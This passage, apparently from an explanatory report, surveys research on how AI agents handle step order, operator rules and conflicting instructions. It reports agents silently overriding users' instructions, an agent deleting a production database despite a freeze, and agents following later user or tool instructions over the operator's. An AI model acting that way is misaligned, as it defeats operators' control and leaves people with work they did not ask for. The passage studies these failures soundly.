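| Learned graph only | 4 of 6 | 34 seconds | 3,501 |
| Learned graph, with a model taking over after errors | 6 of 6 | 225 seconds | 79,406 |
| Model only, without written reasoning | 3 of 6 | 1,319 seconds | 233,994 |
| Model only, with written reasoning | 4 of 6 | 2,580 seconds | 381,794 |

The version with a backup model used about a fifth of the tokens and an eleventh of the time of the model that reasoned about every step. Six tasks are too few to show much about reliability, and the figures exclude the work of collecting the records and five to six hours of computing for each set-up. That preparation could be worthwhile for a job that an agent does every day, but a company that migrates its website once has no records to learn from.

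### Training on different orders

Another approach is to train the model to rely less on order. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, trained three small models on logic problems in two ways. In one, they added a copy of each problem with its premises shuffled and the answer unchanged. In the other, they trained the models on written solutions and added versions with the steps in a different but valid order. GPT-4o mini wrote the solutions and listed the earlier steps that each step used, and a program worked out the valid orderings from that list.

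The table gives average accuracy on three collections of logic problems, with the premises in their original order.

| Model | Answers only | Plus shuffled premises | With solutions | Plus reordered steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.9% | 70.7% | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.9% | 63.1% | 64.6% | 66.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.2% | 58.7% | 65.1% | 68.1% |

Shuffling the premises helped more than reordering the steps. Mistral's gain of more than 14 points is a little misleading, because ordinary training had left it close to chance on two of the three collections. More data alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit, since shuffling still helped when He and colleagues compared models after the same number of training steps.

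It is less clear that the models became less sensitive to order. Before the extra training, they scored at most about three points lower on average when the test premises were shuffled, and the training narrowed that gap in only three of six comparisons. The models mostly became better at these problems regardless of the order of the premises.

When He and colleagues shuffled the solution steps at random, ignoring their dependencies, accuracy was lower than with valid reorderings in 15 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 7.6 points. The drop was largest on FOLIO, the collection whose steps were the most tightly linked. In about half of its training solutions, fewer than a tenth of the possible orderings were valid. More variety is not always better, since shuffling premises and steps together also did worse than reordering the steps alone in 15 of 18 comparisons.

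None of these models had to plan or act. The training data also has the same weak point as the planners, because a language model decided which steps depended on which.

### Adding a reminder to the prompt

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to watch for dependencies. In the household tests by Liu and colleagues, this reminder changed success rates by at most about five percentage points, even though the agents saw it at every step.

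Adding the worked example about the mug helped more. Compared with the original prompt, it raised the success rates of four of the six models by 5 to 17 points, hardly changed a fifth model's, and slightly lowered the strongest model's. The example closely resembled some of the test tasks, so it may not help much with server tasks.

Liu and colleagues recommend dividing a goal into ordered subgoals instead of adding instructions, since the models could already identify the necessary step. They didn't test ordered subgoals, but a scheduler with a correct graph would have much the same effect, because it wouldn't offer the table as a destination until the mug was hot.

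Having a model review each action in advance may not help either. In one run, when the model JEV saw only what had happened so far, it scored putting the unheated mug in a cabinet at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20. After seeing the whole run, it scored the cabinet action at 0.60 and the microwave action at 0.76. Liu and colleagues used scores given in hindsight to train a small model, which completed 86.8% of the tasks with a required order, far more than JEV had.

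### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What it needs | Effect on false dependencies | Effect on missed dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and scheduler | descriptions of the tools, usually a few worked examples | keeps any that the planner writes | keeps any that the planner overlooks |
| Checks during the run | a contract for every step | none | catches those the contracts cover |
| BPOP | varied records of the same job, and the inputs and outputs of each tool | removes those that the records contradict | keeps them fairly rare when coverage is high |
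| Training on reordered problems | access to the model's weights, problems with known answers | not measured | not measured |
| Reminder or worked example | a slightly longer prompt | not measured | little from a reminder, uneven from an example |

Only BPOP does much about false dependencies, and it needs a job that agents have already done many times in different ways. An operator who rents a closed model can't retrain it, so for a new job the planner is the only option left. Its main advantage may be that people can read what it writes. The migration's graph has only five arrows. An operator who knows the system could check them in a minute and would have a good chance of noticing that no arrow connects the switch to the notice.

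## When an operator's sequence is itself a rule

An operator who checks the migration's graph may want to add an arrow between two steps that don't depend on each other. Suppose the company's auditors want the customer database exported before any work starts on the new server. The server build would succeed without the export, so an agent that looks only for dependencies will start both at once. But the operator's authority makes the order binding, so the agent has to finish the export before it starts the build.

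Customer service has many rules like this. "Verify identity, then discuss the account" is one, because a support agent can tell a stranger an account's balance without any command failing.

### Four reasons for a sequence

Suppose a company gives its support agent these instructions: "Ask for the account number, then open the account. Verify the customer's identity, then discuss the account. Check the invoices, then the delivery records. Before closing, write a summary and update the contact preferences."

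Each sentence puts one step before another for a different reason. The agent can't open an account without its number. Privacy law forbids discussing the account with a stranger. Staff look at invoices first because most complaints used to be about them. The summary comes before the preferences only because the writer had to mention one of them first.

| Sequence | Reason | Evidence an agent could use | Cost of breaking it | Cost of keeping it |
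|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, then account | causal need | the account tool asks for a number | an error message and another try | none |
| Identity, then discussion | policy | the operator's wording, a stated reason, knowledge of the law | a stranger learns private facts, which nobody can undo | a minute or so per call |
| Invoices, then deliveries | habit | records of staff doing it the other way round, or the operator's answer to a question | usually none | a slower answer when the delivery is the problem |
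| Summary, then preferences | accident of wording | neither tool uses the other's output | none | a short wait if both could run at once |

An agent can often check whether a later step causally depends on an earlier one by trying the later step first. It can't check this way whether an operator's policy requires that order, because the later step may work even when the policy forbids it, and trying it out of order would already break the policy.

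Past records are not much better. If staff always work in the same order, the records can't show whether that order is a rule or a habit, as with the migration. And if staff have often skipped the identity check and still closed the call, Li and colleagues' method may classify the order as free.

The agent doesn't have to be certain that the order is a rule, however. If breaking a real rule is k times as bad as keeping a needless one, the agent should keep the order whenever the probability that the rule is real exceeds 1/(k + 1). With k = 10, as in the earlier calculation, that is about 9%. For a disclosure of private data, k might be 1,000, which lowers the threshold to about 0.1%. Breaking the order does no harm for the summary and the preferences, so the agent can ignore it there. The agent's caution should therefore depend on what the later step could do, and very little on that step's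 position in the list.

The agent also has to work out what a rule covers. To verify a caller's date of birth, it may have to open the account. The instruction allows this, since it restricts only discussion. It is less clear whether the agent may read the invoices while the caller looks for a password, because some companies restrict who may look at an account as well as what staff may say about it.

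### Asking questions in a fixed order

In *FIREBENCH*, Zhang, Bei and colleagues (2026) tested agents on sequences whose order probably had no reason except the instruction. In 200 simulated support sessions, a model had to collect 10 to 15 pieces of information from a customer in strict order, asking exactly one question per turn. They drew the items at random from a pool of about 70. The same model played the customer in a separate conversation, using prepared answers.

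GPT-4.1 did best of the 11 models, all from 2025, completing 76.3% of the sessions correctly, and gpt-oss-120b did worst with 47.8%. Reasoning made little difference. It raised GPT-5.1's score from 52.5% to 53.5% and Qwen3 235B's from 69.8% to 72.0%, but lowered Kimi K2's from 63.0% to 61.0%.

A session has many chances to go wrong, so these scores are compatible with a fairly low error rate per question. If a session had 12 or 13 questions and the chance of error were the same for each, GPT-4.1 would get about 98% of them right and gpt-oss-120b about 94%. Some of the errors had nothing to do with order. The agent also had to return the customer's answers unchanged and avoid leaking information, and Zhang and colleagues give a single score that covers these requirements as well as order.

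The task is easier than following the lists with jumps that Jaffe and colleagues used, since the agent only has to take the next item. A model that treats every list as a chain should do well here, which makes the failures more surprising. They suggest that a model can favour listed order when answering questions about recipes and still lose its place in a list.

### Obedience or habit

*From Plan to Action* examines longer jobs, using 21,120 runs in which the coding agent SWE-agent tried to fix reported bugs with one of four models. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. The researchers varied this setup by removing the plan, dropping or adding a phase, swapping two phases, or repeating the plan every five steps.

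They score order by taking the first appearance of each phase and finding the largest set of phases that appear in the plan's order. The score is the size of that set divided by the number of phases in the plan. Suppose the plan puts the patch before reproduction, but the agent reproduces the bug first and does everything else as planned. At most three of the four phases are in the plan's order, so the score is 3/4. A skipped phase also lowers the score, because it can't belong to the set.

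Devstral-small followed the standard plan closely, evidently because the plan matched its habit. When the researchers repeated that plan every five steps, the model scored 0.99 for order in the runs that fixed the bug. When the plan put the patch before reproduction, it scored 0.75, which is what an agent gets by carrying out all four phases in the standard order. It also mostly worked in the standard order when it had no plan.

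DeepSeek-V3's compliance with the swapped plan is no better evidence of obedience, because the model also often went straight to the patch when it had no plan. In its successful runs with the swapped plan, it scored 0.67 both for order and for the share of phases it carried out, so it skipped about a third of the phases and did the rest in the required order.

A test of a support agent could mislead an operator in the same way. If most support conversations in the model's training data begin with an identity check, the agent may verify identity first regardless of its instructions. The operator would learn more by testing with an unusual but harmless sequence, such as asking for the reason for the call before the caller's name.

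The researchers conclude that agents prioritize a workflow that suits them over the prescribed order, and that strict compliance is "neither necessary nor always beneficial". Some of their results support this. Each model consistently fixed between 4 and 16 bugs only when it had no plan. In these cases, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty test, and it then kept revising the patch to pass that test. But every model fixed fewer bugs overall without the plan.

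This conclusion doesn't extend to sequences that the operator requires. The plan in the study is advice about how to fix a bug, so a working fix is good evidence that departing from the plan did no harm. In a support call, answering the customer's question doesn't show that it was all right to skip the identity check.

### Sequences that agents fail to notice

*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), another study of coding agents, treats departing from a stated order as an error even if the result works. It gave agents 358 programming tasks with detailed requirements, such as which files to leave alone and what to report, and linked some of the requirements by three types of relation. "And" means that the agent has to meet both requirements. "Then" means that it also has to meet them in the stated order, so an agent told to reproduce a bug and then fix it fails if it starts with the fix.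 "Priority" means that when two requirements conflict, the agent has to meet the more important one.

On average, agents satisfied 64.0% of the "priority" relations, 58.1% of the "and" relations and 46.7% of the "then" relations. With both "and" and "then", the agent must meet both requirements, so the gap of about 11 percentage points between them roughly indicates how much difficulty the order adds, though the requirements joined by "then" may be harder in themselves.

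The scoring of order is also less reliable than the rest. A language model scored many of the relations, and it sometimes passed runs that contained both actions in the wrong order, which human engineers would have failed. The true figure for "then" may therefore be somewhat lower than 46.7%.

Zhu and colleagues had a model label the likely reason for each of 20,726 failures. Across all requirements and relations, the most common label was "not perceived" (38.2%), followed by "deprioritized" (21.9%). The model more often labelled failures on "then" as "not perceived" or "partial compliance", and failures on "and" and "priority" as "deprioritized". If the labels are right, agents break many sequences because they miss the instruction about order, and few because they consider it and reject it. However, the labels are informed guesses, because the labelling model was given only the requirement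 and the judge's reasoning.

The swapped plan suggests a different explanation, that the agent follows its habit instead of the instruction. Each explanation may be true of some agents. A reminder should help an agent that has lost track of a sequence but may do little for one with a strong habit. In *From Plan to Action*, repeating the standard plan improved DeepSeek-V3's compliance and raised all four models' success rates. The study did not repeat the swapped plan, so it does not show whether reminders can overcome Devstral-small's habit.

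An operator can't rely on failed tasks to reveal broken rules. On average, adding the requirements changed an agent's task completion rate by only 0.7 percentage points. The best agent in the study, Cline with Claude Opus 4.8, completed 43.6% of the tasks but met every requirement in only 19.0%. So in at least 24.6% of the tasks, it produced working code but broke at least one requirement.

### When two sources prescribe different sequences

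A caller might say, "Tell me my balance first, then I'll give you my date of birth." The agent then has one sequence from the operator and another from the caller, and can follow only one.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, studied conflicts of this kind in 14 open models from three families. Their 1,080 scenarios include 240 about order. In one, the agent has to prepare software for release. One instruction says "Run build, then test, then lint" (linting checks code style), and another puts linting before testing. The scenarios are meant to make every order equally sensible, so that only an instruction's source and placement can favour it. The instructions come from the operator, a settings file, the user, a tool's output or a saved note. A program identifies the agent's choice from the order of its actions.

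The study gives no separate results for the ordering scenarios. The table pools them with the other kinds of task, such as choosing a tool or an output format. It shows how often replies followed the earlier of two conflicting instructions, counting only replies that followed one or the other. The ranges cover models of different sizes, with and without reasoning.

| Where the two instructions stand | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
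|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the system message | 64–76% | 77–89% | 67–71% |
| User's instruction and saved note, in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| User's instruction and saved note, in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Operator's in the system message, another source's later | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

Operators normally put their standing instructions in the system message. When a different sequence arrived later, the Qwen models usually followed it instead of the one in the system message. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank the operator above the user, and when they acted, they usually followed the operator's sequence. But they often did nothing or asked a question instead. Counting those replies, the larger gpt-oss model followed the operator only 51% of the time.

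Laddha and colleagues compared putting an operator's instruction in the system message with putting the same text in a user message labelled as the operator's policy. Their figures are the closest to a measure of ordering alone, but they combine ordering scenarios with scenarios about refusing an action. Using the system message made gpt-oss 19 to 26 percentage points more likely to follow the operator. It made Qwen clearly less likely to do so in 20 of 24 set-ups, by as much as 29 points.

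When revising a procedure, deleting the old sequence is safer than leaving it in the system message and adding the new one at the bottom. The top row of the table suggests that agents may go on following the old sequence if it is still there. The operator wouldn't learn this from the replies, since at most 2.9% of them mentioned a conflict or hedged.

These results may understate how reliably models would follow a rule about identity checks. The order of testing and linting was arbitrary by design, but a model can see why a company verifies a caller before discussing an account. Knowing the reason might make the model keep to the rule when the caller objects, though the study doesn't test this.

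### One behaviour, two verdicts

The auditors' rule adds an arrow from the export (A) to the server build (C). The build now starts at minute 30, the whole migration takes 105 minutes instead of 75, and only five of the ten valid orderings remain. An agent that follows the rule and an agent that wrongly believes the build needs the exported file will do the same thing. Both would pass a test of compliance, but would be marked wrong for the extra 30 minutes on a test of dependencies.

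The recipe tests penalize a model for treating listed order as necessary, while FireBench and ANCHOR penalize it for departing from a stated order. An agent can satisfy both by keeping two sets of arrows, one for dependencies (D) and one for the operator's binding orders (B). It should plan with D ∪ B but use D alone to answer what a step needs in order to work. If the auditors withdraw their rule, the agent deletes one arrow from B and returns to the 75-minute schedule. An agent that wrongly believed the build itself required that order would keep following it.

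Keeping the sets apart also helps when they conflict, because the agent can tell which arrows the operator can remove. Suppose the operator requires that customers receive the notice before the switch, but the notice says that the move is complete. The rule gives F→E and the wording of the notice gives E→F, which is a cycle, so no ordering satisfies both. The agent should ask the operator to change the notice or the rule.

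The word "must" can refer to a dependency in D or to an order that someone has imposed. "Must Step 6 happen before Step 8?" is a question about D when it concerns a cake, because nobody has imposed an order on the cook. The same question about a bank's procedure could be about either, and an agent might answer correctly about one when the question was about the other.

None of these studies tests whether one agent can keep the listed order when told to and ignore it otherwise, given the same steps. GPT-5.1 was tested in both FireBench and the recipe study by Roccabruna and colleagues, and did poorly in both. It kept the required order in about half of its FireBench support sessions, and on written recipe steps it did no better than always answering "independent". A model that followed every list should have done well in the support sessions, so a general tendency to follow listed order can't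 explain both results. A better experiment would give an agent the same independent steps twice, once with "Keep to this order" and once with "Any order will do", and check whether only the first wording makes it wait for one step to finish before starting the next.

### What the operator has to write

The support instructions above can't reliably produce both kinds of good behaviour, because they use "then" both for an order the law requires and for one that is only habit. A clearer version might read: "Tell the caller nothing from the account until the identity check has succeeded. The law requires this even if the caller asks you to skip the check. If the check fails, transfer the call to a person. Do everything else in whatever order is quickest."

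This version attaches the rule to the risky action rather than to a position in a list, so the rule still holds when the conversation goes unexpectedly. It requires the check to succeed, whereas an agent could read "verify identity" as only asking for a date of birth. The stated reason gives the agent evidence that the order is policy, and the words about the caller establish in advance which source takes precedence. The last sentence matters just as much for speed, because without it Grice's maxim of orderliness would support reading the remaining steps as a required sequence.

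Explicit wording of this kind should help, but none of the four studies tested it, and the nearest evidence is mixed. Laddha and colleagues gave each instruction a priority number and told the models that lower numbers take priority. Among replies that chose an instruction, the largest Qwen 3.5 model followed the rule 95.4% of the time with reasoning and 75.7% without it. When replies that chose no instruction were also counted as failures, no model in the study kept even two priority levels in order 95% of the time.

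If breaking the required order can't be undone, the operator should enforce that order in the software. The tool that provides account details can return an error until the identity tool has recorded a success. This turns the policy into a real dependency. A premature call fails visibly, and the agent can learn the order from the tool's description, just as it learns that opening an account requires a number. Terraform similarly lets users declare a dependency that doesn't appear as a reference in the configuration.

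Such a lock works only if the model doesn't already have the information. An agent that opens the account to compare dates of birth may also see the balance and could mention it before the check is over. The identity tool should make the comparison itself and return only "yes" or "no".

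## Following the words of an instruction and missing its purpose

Clear wording and software locks protect only the rules an operator has thought of. If the operator leaves out something the task needs, or lists the steps in an order that can't work, an agent that follows the instructions exactly will do the wrong thing. An agent can also make the opposite mistake of deciding it knows better and quietly doing something else.

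Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, give an exact definition of following an instruction too literally. The true requirements, R, are everything the finished work has to satisfy, whether or not anybody has noticed them yet. The stated requirements, R̃, are what the user understands of R and has put into the instruction, and they may be incomplete or mistaken. The inferred requirements, R̂, are the agent's own working estimate of R. Each true requirement is a test that the finished state x either passes (1) or fails (0), and the outcome is the product of all the tests:

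U(x; R) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × rₙ(x)

A single failure makes the outcome, U, zero. In literal execution, the agent treats the stated instruction as the complete specification and infers nothing beyond it, so R̂ always equals R̃. An agent is "outcome aligned" if it reaches U = 1 while the stated requirements are still incomplete.

In the main example, the checkout of an online shop keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that a payment that times out has usually gone through, and only the response got lost. A literal agent adds the module, customers pay twice, and the owner has to come back to complain. An agent that first reads the payment records sees that the shop has already taken the money, and completes the order with one charge. R includes the requirement to charge each order exactly once, which R̃ lacks.

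Instructions often leave out something important. In a study by Liu and colleagues, annotators who read 100 real conversations between programmers and coding agents found such gaps in 56% of the opening instructions. They judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements before the user stated them. A careful reading at the start would have caught fewer, because some of the evidence, such as error messages, appeared only during the work.

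### Testing agents on what the user left out

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, TiGanEval, with 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task has five true requirements, and the agent can discover all of them from the code, the records or its own experiments. The opening instruction covers none of the five in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. The agent can submit its work up to four times. A language model plays the user, and when a submission fails, it is given one visible consequence, such as a double charge, and writes a new instruction.

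The researchers ran each model with two prompts. The first required literal execution, and the second told the model to treat the instruction as evidence, inspect the project and ask questions when needed. For comparison, they ran the second prompt with an instruction that stated every requirement, and allowed only one submission in that run. In the table, the score is the average share of requirements met, and success means meeting all five.

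| Model | Literal, score | As evidence, score | As evidence, success | As evidence, success by fourth submission | Everything stated, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.9% | 48.8% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28.1% | 50.6% | 4.7% | 28.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9% | 41.6% | 3.1% | 23.4% | 60.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 34.7% | 68.8% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 47.5% | 69.4% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
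| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 50.3% | 66.3% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 41.6% | 58.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| MiMo v2.6 Flash | 30.6% | 55.3% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 82.8% |

The first-submission success rates of these eight models, which Liu and colleagues class as frontier models, fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when the instruction was incomplete. Treating the instruction as evidence rather than executing it literally raised their scores by 16 to 34 points. Their success rates rose less, by 2 to 19 points, because missing one requirement fails the whole task.

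The difference of 16 to 34 points is between two opposite instructions. An ordinary prompt gives neither and probably produces a result in between, so an operator shouldn't expect to gain that much by adding a sentence to a prompt.

The literal prompt also didn't make the models fully literal. The opening instructions cover an average of about 0.7 of the five requirements, or 14%, yet the models scored 26% to 50% with that prompt. DeepSeek met all five requirements in 18.8% of tasks, although no instruction covered more than two. A competent programmer would probably meet some of the requirements without being told. A fully literal agent would have done worse, so the comparison may understate the value of inference.

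Complaints from the user helped, but the eight models often fixed only the reported instance and left the underlying rule unmet, for example by correcting one duplicate charge without preventing the next. After a complaint, they met the requirement behind it by the next submission in 45% of cases and by the one after that in another 15%.

Writing a plan first also failed to raise the success rate of any of the three models tested, and Kimi K3's score fell from 68.8% to 55.3%. The agents often stopped exploring too soon and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task. A dependency graph could have the same weakness if the agent writes it before looking at the system.

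*Implicit Intelligence* (2026), which tests agents on what users leave unsaid, found a similar difficulty in slightly older models. GPT-5.2 Pro passed about 48% of the paper's scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5%. Open-weight models often went ahead with dangerous operations that the leading closed models refused.

### Evidence the agents did not use

Liu and colleagues audited 100 failed runs with incomplete instructions and assigned each a main cause.

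| Main cause of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent made up a rule in place of one that the project documented | 25 |
| The agent's own test printed the violation, but it never fixed it | 21 |
| The agent fixed the reported case and left the rule unmet | 11 |
| The agent followed the owner's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10 |
| The agent never ran the test that would have settled the question | 5 |
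| A repair broke something that had worked | 4 |
| The agent got stuck, for example repeating the same call or running out of room | 24 |

The last figure is weak evidence about requirements, because 14 of those 24 runs came from four small models that could barely do the tasks.

Only ten runs failed mainly because the agent trusted the owner too much. The most common cause of failure was that the agent went beyond the instruction and guessed the rule wrong. Encouraging an agent to look for the purpose of an instruction may therefore lead to some new kinds of confident mistakes, unless the agent also checks its guess against the project.

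### How far this applies to the order of steps

TiGanEval covers missing requirements, not step order. Its lesson applies to a list of steps only if the list differs from what the task needs, following the list does harm, and the agent can discover the right order and has the authority to use it.

A list read as a chain, with each step depending on the one before it, usually differs from what the task needs, as in the server migration. If the list is workable, reading it this way adds dependencies the task doesn't have, whereas the instructions in TiGanEval state too little.

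That affects whether following an instruction literally does harm. An agent that follows the first version of the migration message from top to bottom satisfies every real dependency, so U = 1. It may finish 50 minutes late, but this fails a requirement only if the deadline was a requirement. Following the second version literally, which begins with switching traffic, breaks real dependencies. Something similar happens in the TiGanEval tasks where the owner has a mistaken idea, such as wanting to split database text at every comma when some of the values contain commas.

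Whether an agent can discover the right order depends on the kind of evidence available. Liu and colleagues made every requirement discoverable, but the models found some much more easily than others. With incomplete instructions, the eight models kept 56% to 81% of their full-information score on software tasks, where running the project tends to expose a violation. They kept 30% to 66% on research tasks, where the agent had to read the requirement out of records. An import that fails because a file is missing resembles the software tasks. The more damaging mistake, switching traffic so that customers reach an empty database, is more like the research tasks because the switch itself succeeds.

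The comparison fails on the question of authority. A TiGanEval agent that meets all five requirements has done what the owner needed, so the result justifies its inference. But a good result can't justify breaking an order that policy requires, and the agent may find no trace of the auditors' rule in the system. The lesson therefore applies best to a list that can't work as written, where the agent can find evidence of the dependency, and it gives little reason to rearrange a list that works.

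### Changing an instruction without saying so

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) measured the opposite failure, silent override, in which a reply weakens or alters the user's instructions without flagging the change. The study gave 15 models the same 145 lawful and clear requests from 12 business areas, for a total of 2,175 evaluations. The requests included drafting negotiated payment terms, writing a staff policy and updating an internal programming interface. A model may disagree, but it has to write what the user requested or keep its suggestions clearly separate from the main draft. For example, if a company has agreed to pay its supplier within 30 days, a draft with a 60-day term would be an override, but a correct draft with a note recommending 60 days would not.

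| Model | Silent overrides | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 of 145 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 of 145 | 29.7% |
| Other 13 models together | 109 of 1,885 | 5.8% |

Among the other 13 models, Gemini 4 Neon had the highest rate (13.8%), and GPT-6.2 Sol's was 12.4%. The Claude figures count requests without a usable result as non-overrides. If those requests are excluded, the rates are 46.3% for Opus and 35.8% for Fable.

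The difference between the two Claude models and the rest was far too large to be chance. It was widest in legal work (70.8% for the Claude models against 19.9% for the rest), human resources (66.7% against 5.1%), healthcare operations (65.4% against 5.9%) and financial and wealth management (65.4% against 6.5%). If the requests were spread evenly, each Claude percentage comes from about two dozen replies, so their exact ranking means little.

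AlShikh co-founded Writer, a company that has sold its own language models to businesses and so competes with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The figures may still be right, but deciding whether a draft "weakens" an instruction takes judgement, so it would be good for someone without a stake in the result to try to reproduce it.

AlShikh also challenged the Claude models about 65 of the overrides, over four turns each. In 75.4% of these cases the model admitted substituting its own judgement, and in 20.0% it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. The admissions add little evidence, because a model that tends to agree with its user may accept an accusation whether or not it is true. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) argues, in discussing complaints against Claude, that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. The difference between the request and the draft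 is better evidence of an override.

Two other studies suggest that the problem extends beyond one test and one company's models. In *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a simulated founder spent ten turns discussing how to take a company public, then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies carried out that decision cleanly. Some wrote an email announcing a pause or a delay instead, and others withheld the email. The models gave the earlier discussion more weight than the latest instruction, a mistake that is relevant to agents. All 90 replies came from a single conversation history, so the exact rate may not apply elsewhere.

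*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes cases in which a model silently reverses the content it was asked to work with. The paper attributes these reversals to alignment training, the stage that teaches a model to behave acceptably, and gives examples in which GPT-4o still reversed content under a prompt meant to prevent it. If that explanation is right, an operator can't rely on the wording of a prompt alone to stop the reversals.

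None of these studies tested the order of steps. The closest example is the coding agent built on Devstral-small, which kept reproducing bugs before fixing them even though its plan put the fix first.

An agent can avoid both failures in the payment case. It writes the retry module the owner asked for, adds a check that the first payment failed, and tells the owner about the check. The instruction doesn't rule out such a check. Reordering listed steps is harder to defend, because the operator may have chosen the order on purpose. An agent should therefore need better evidence to move a listed step than to add a missing precaution.

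### Which instructions are mandatory

How much evidence the agent needs also depends on whether the operator meant the sequence as a rule or as advice. This question arises with AgentPex, a tool that Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) built in *Willful Disobedience*. It uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions, then has a model check the record of a run against them. Some of the rules concern order, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing an account.

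In one AgentPex example, a customer has seven flight reservations and suspects that some are mistakes. The agent finds the clashes and cancels two reservations at the customer's request. The usual test gives it full marks because the database ends up correct, but AgentPex gives it 85 out of 100. Four times, the agent wrote to the customer in the same message as a tool call, which its instructions forbid. It also made a few comments, such as that the new itinerary "makes more sense", and never looked up the reservations again to confirm that the cancellations had worked.

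The requirements behind these faults differ considerably in authority. The operator's instructions ban combining text with a tool call, although doing so caused no visible harm here. The missing confirmation matters more in practice, since a cancellation can fail without an error message, but the confirmation step comes from a plan that AgentPex generated for the task. An operator might consider that step essential, sensible or unnecessary.

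AgentPex extracts policy rules only if the instructions state them explicitly, and for rules about replies it looks for words such as "always", "never" and "must". Its checks also distinguish serious failures from minor slips. That is a reasonable way to audit a run, but only the operator can say what they would have been willing to waive, such as the habit of checking invoices first.

Stating a rule doesn't ensure that agents follow it, however. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared the standing instructions in 268 software projects with 6,541 changes that coding agents made to those projects. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others essentially never. An operator would learn little about any one rule from an average compliance rate, so it is worth testing the important ones separately.

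### What OpenAI asks of its models

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, and asks models to use judgement in situations the instructions don't address. This is close to treating people's instructions as unusually strong evidence of what they value.

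OpenAI's Model Spec, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns that a model that follows instructions only literally "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed", in cases that people did not fully anticipate. It also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency by substituting its own judgement. The Spec's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its own prediction as "a decision the user has already made". The Spec applies the same approach to instructions from developers, a group that includes most operators.

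If an agent applied this to a list of steps, it would tell the operator that the traffic switch seems to come too early, and explain why, before acting on a different order. The passage is less helpful when nobody is available to answer. It also describes what OpenAI wants, and OpenAI acknowledges that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

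### Obey, reorder or ask

An agent that doubts the order of the steps it was given can follow that order, change it and report the change, or ask before continuing. None of these studies compares the three policies, but a calculation with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on.

Suppose the migration instructions say to draft the customer notice and then build the new server, but the agent suspects that the build needn't wait. Building early is reversible, since the agent can delete the server. The instructions also say to wipe the old machine and then check that the new server has every customer record, and the agent suspects that the check should come first. If it wipes the machine first, any records missing from the new server are permanently lost. The table gives the minutes of work each choice would take.

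| | Build the server | Wipe the old machine |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying, if the listed order is a mistake | 20 | 10,000 |
| Reordering, if the operator needed the listed order | 5 | 60 |
| Asking and waiting for a reply | 30 | 30 |

Let q be the probability that the listed order is a mistake. For the build, obeying has an expected loss of 20q, and reordering has an expected loss of 5(1 − q). Both are always below 30, the loss from waiting for an answer, so asking isn't worthwhile. Reordering is better than obeying when q is above 20%.

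For the wipe, the expected loss is 10,000q from obeying and 60(1 − q) from reordering. Obeying is best only if q is below 0.3%, so the agent must be almost certain that the list is right. Asking is best when q is between 0.3% and 50%, and reordering is best when q is above 50%.

#### The case for obeying

When an agent obeys the listed order, an operator can tell from the list what it will do, and an auditor can compare the list with the record. Obedience also protects rules whose reasons the agent can't see. Suppose the auditors want the notice drafted before the build, and breaking their rule is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes. Reordering would then be better than obeying only if q were above 98%. Deleting the server wouldn't undo the breach, so the company may be unable to undo the effects of a step that can be reversed on the machine.

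The argument against following a list exactly as written is that a mistake in it can lead the agent to wipe data or charge a shop's customers twice. An operator who makes such a mistake probably wants the agent to notice it before the damage is done. Following the list literally does little harm when a step can be undone, but when it can't, the only safeguard is the operator getting the list right the first time.

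#### The case for reordering and reporting

This policy saves time on free steps and doesn't require the operator to be available. Reporting the change keeps it from being a silent override. For the server build, the agent could write, "I started the build while drafting the notice, because neither depends on the other. I can delete the server if you wanted the notice first."

The report is only useful if the operator can still act on it, and even an immediate and honest report does not restore a deleted database. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists cases in which agents exceeded their instructions, including one in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a founder's production database despite an explicit freeze.

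It therefore matters whether the agent delays an irreversible step or brings it forward. Checking the records before the wipe only delays it, and the worst likely result is a missed deadline for returning the machine. If the list had put the check first and the agent had wiped the machine early to save time, the possible loss from reordering would have been 10,000 minutes instead of 60. An agent can sometimes delay an irreversible step on its own judgement, but it should have permission before bringing one forward.

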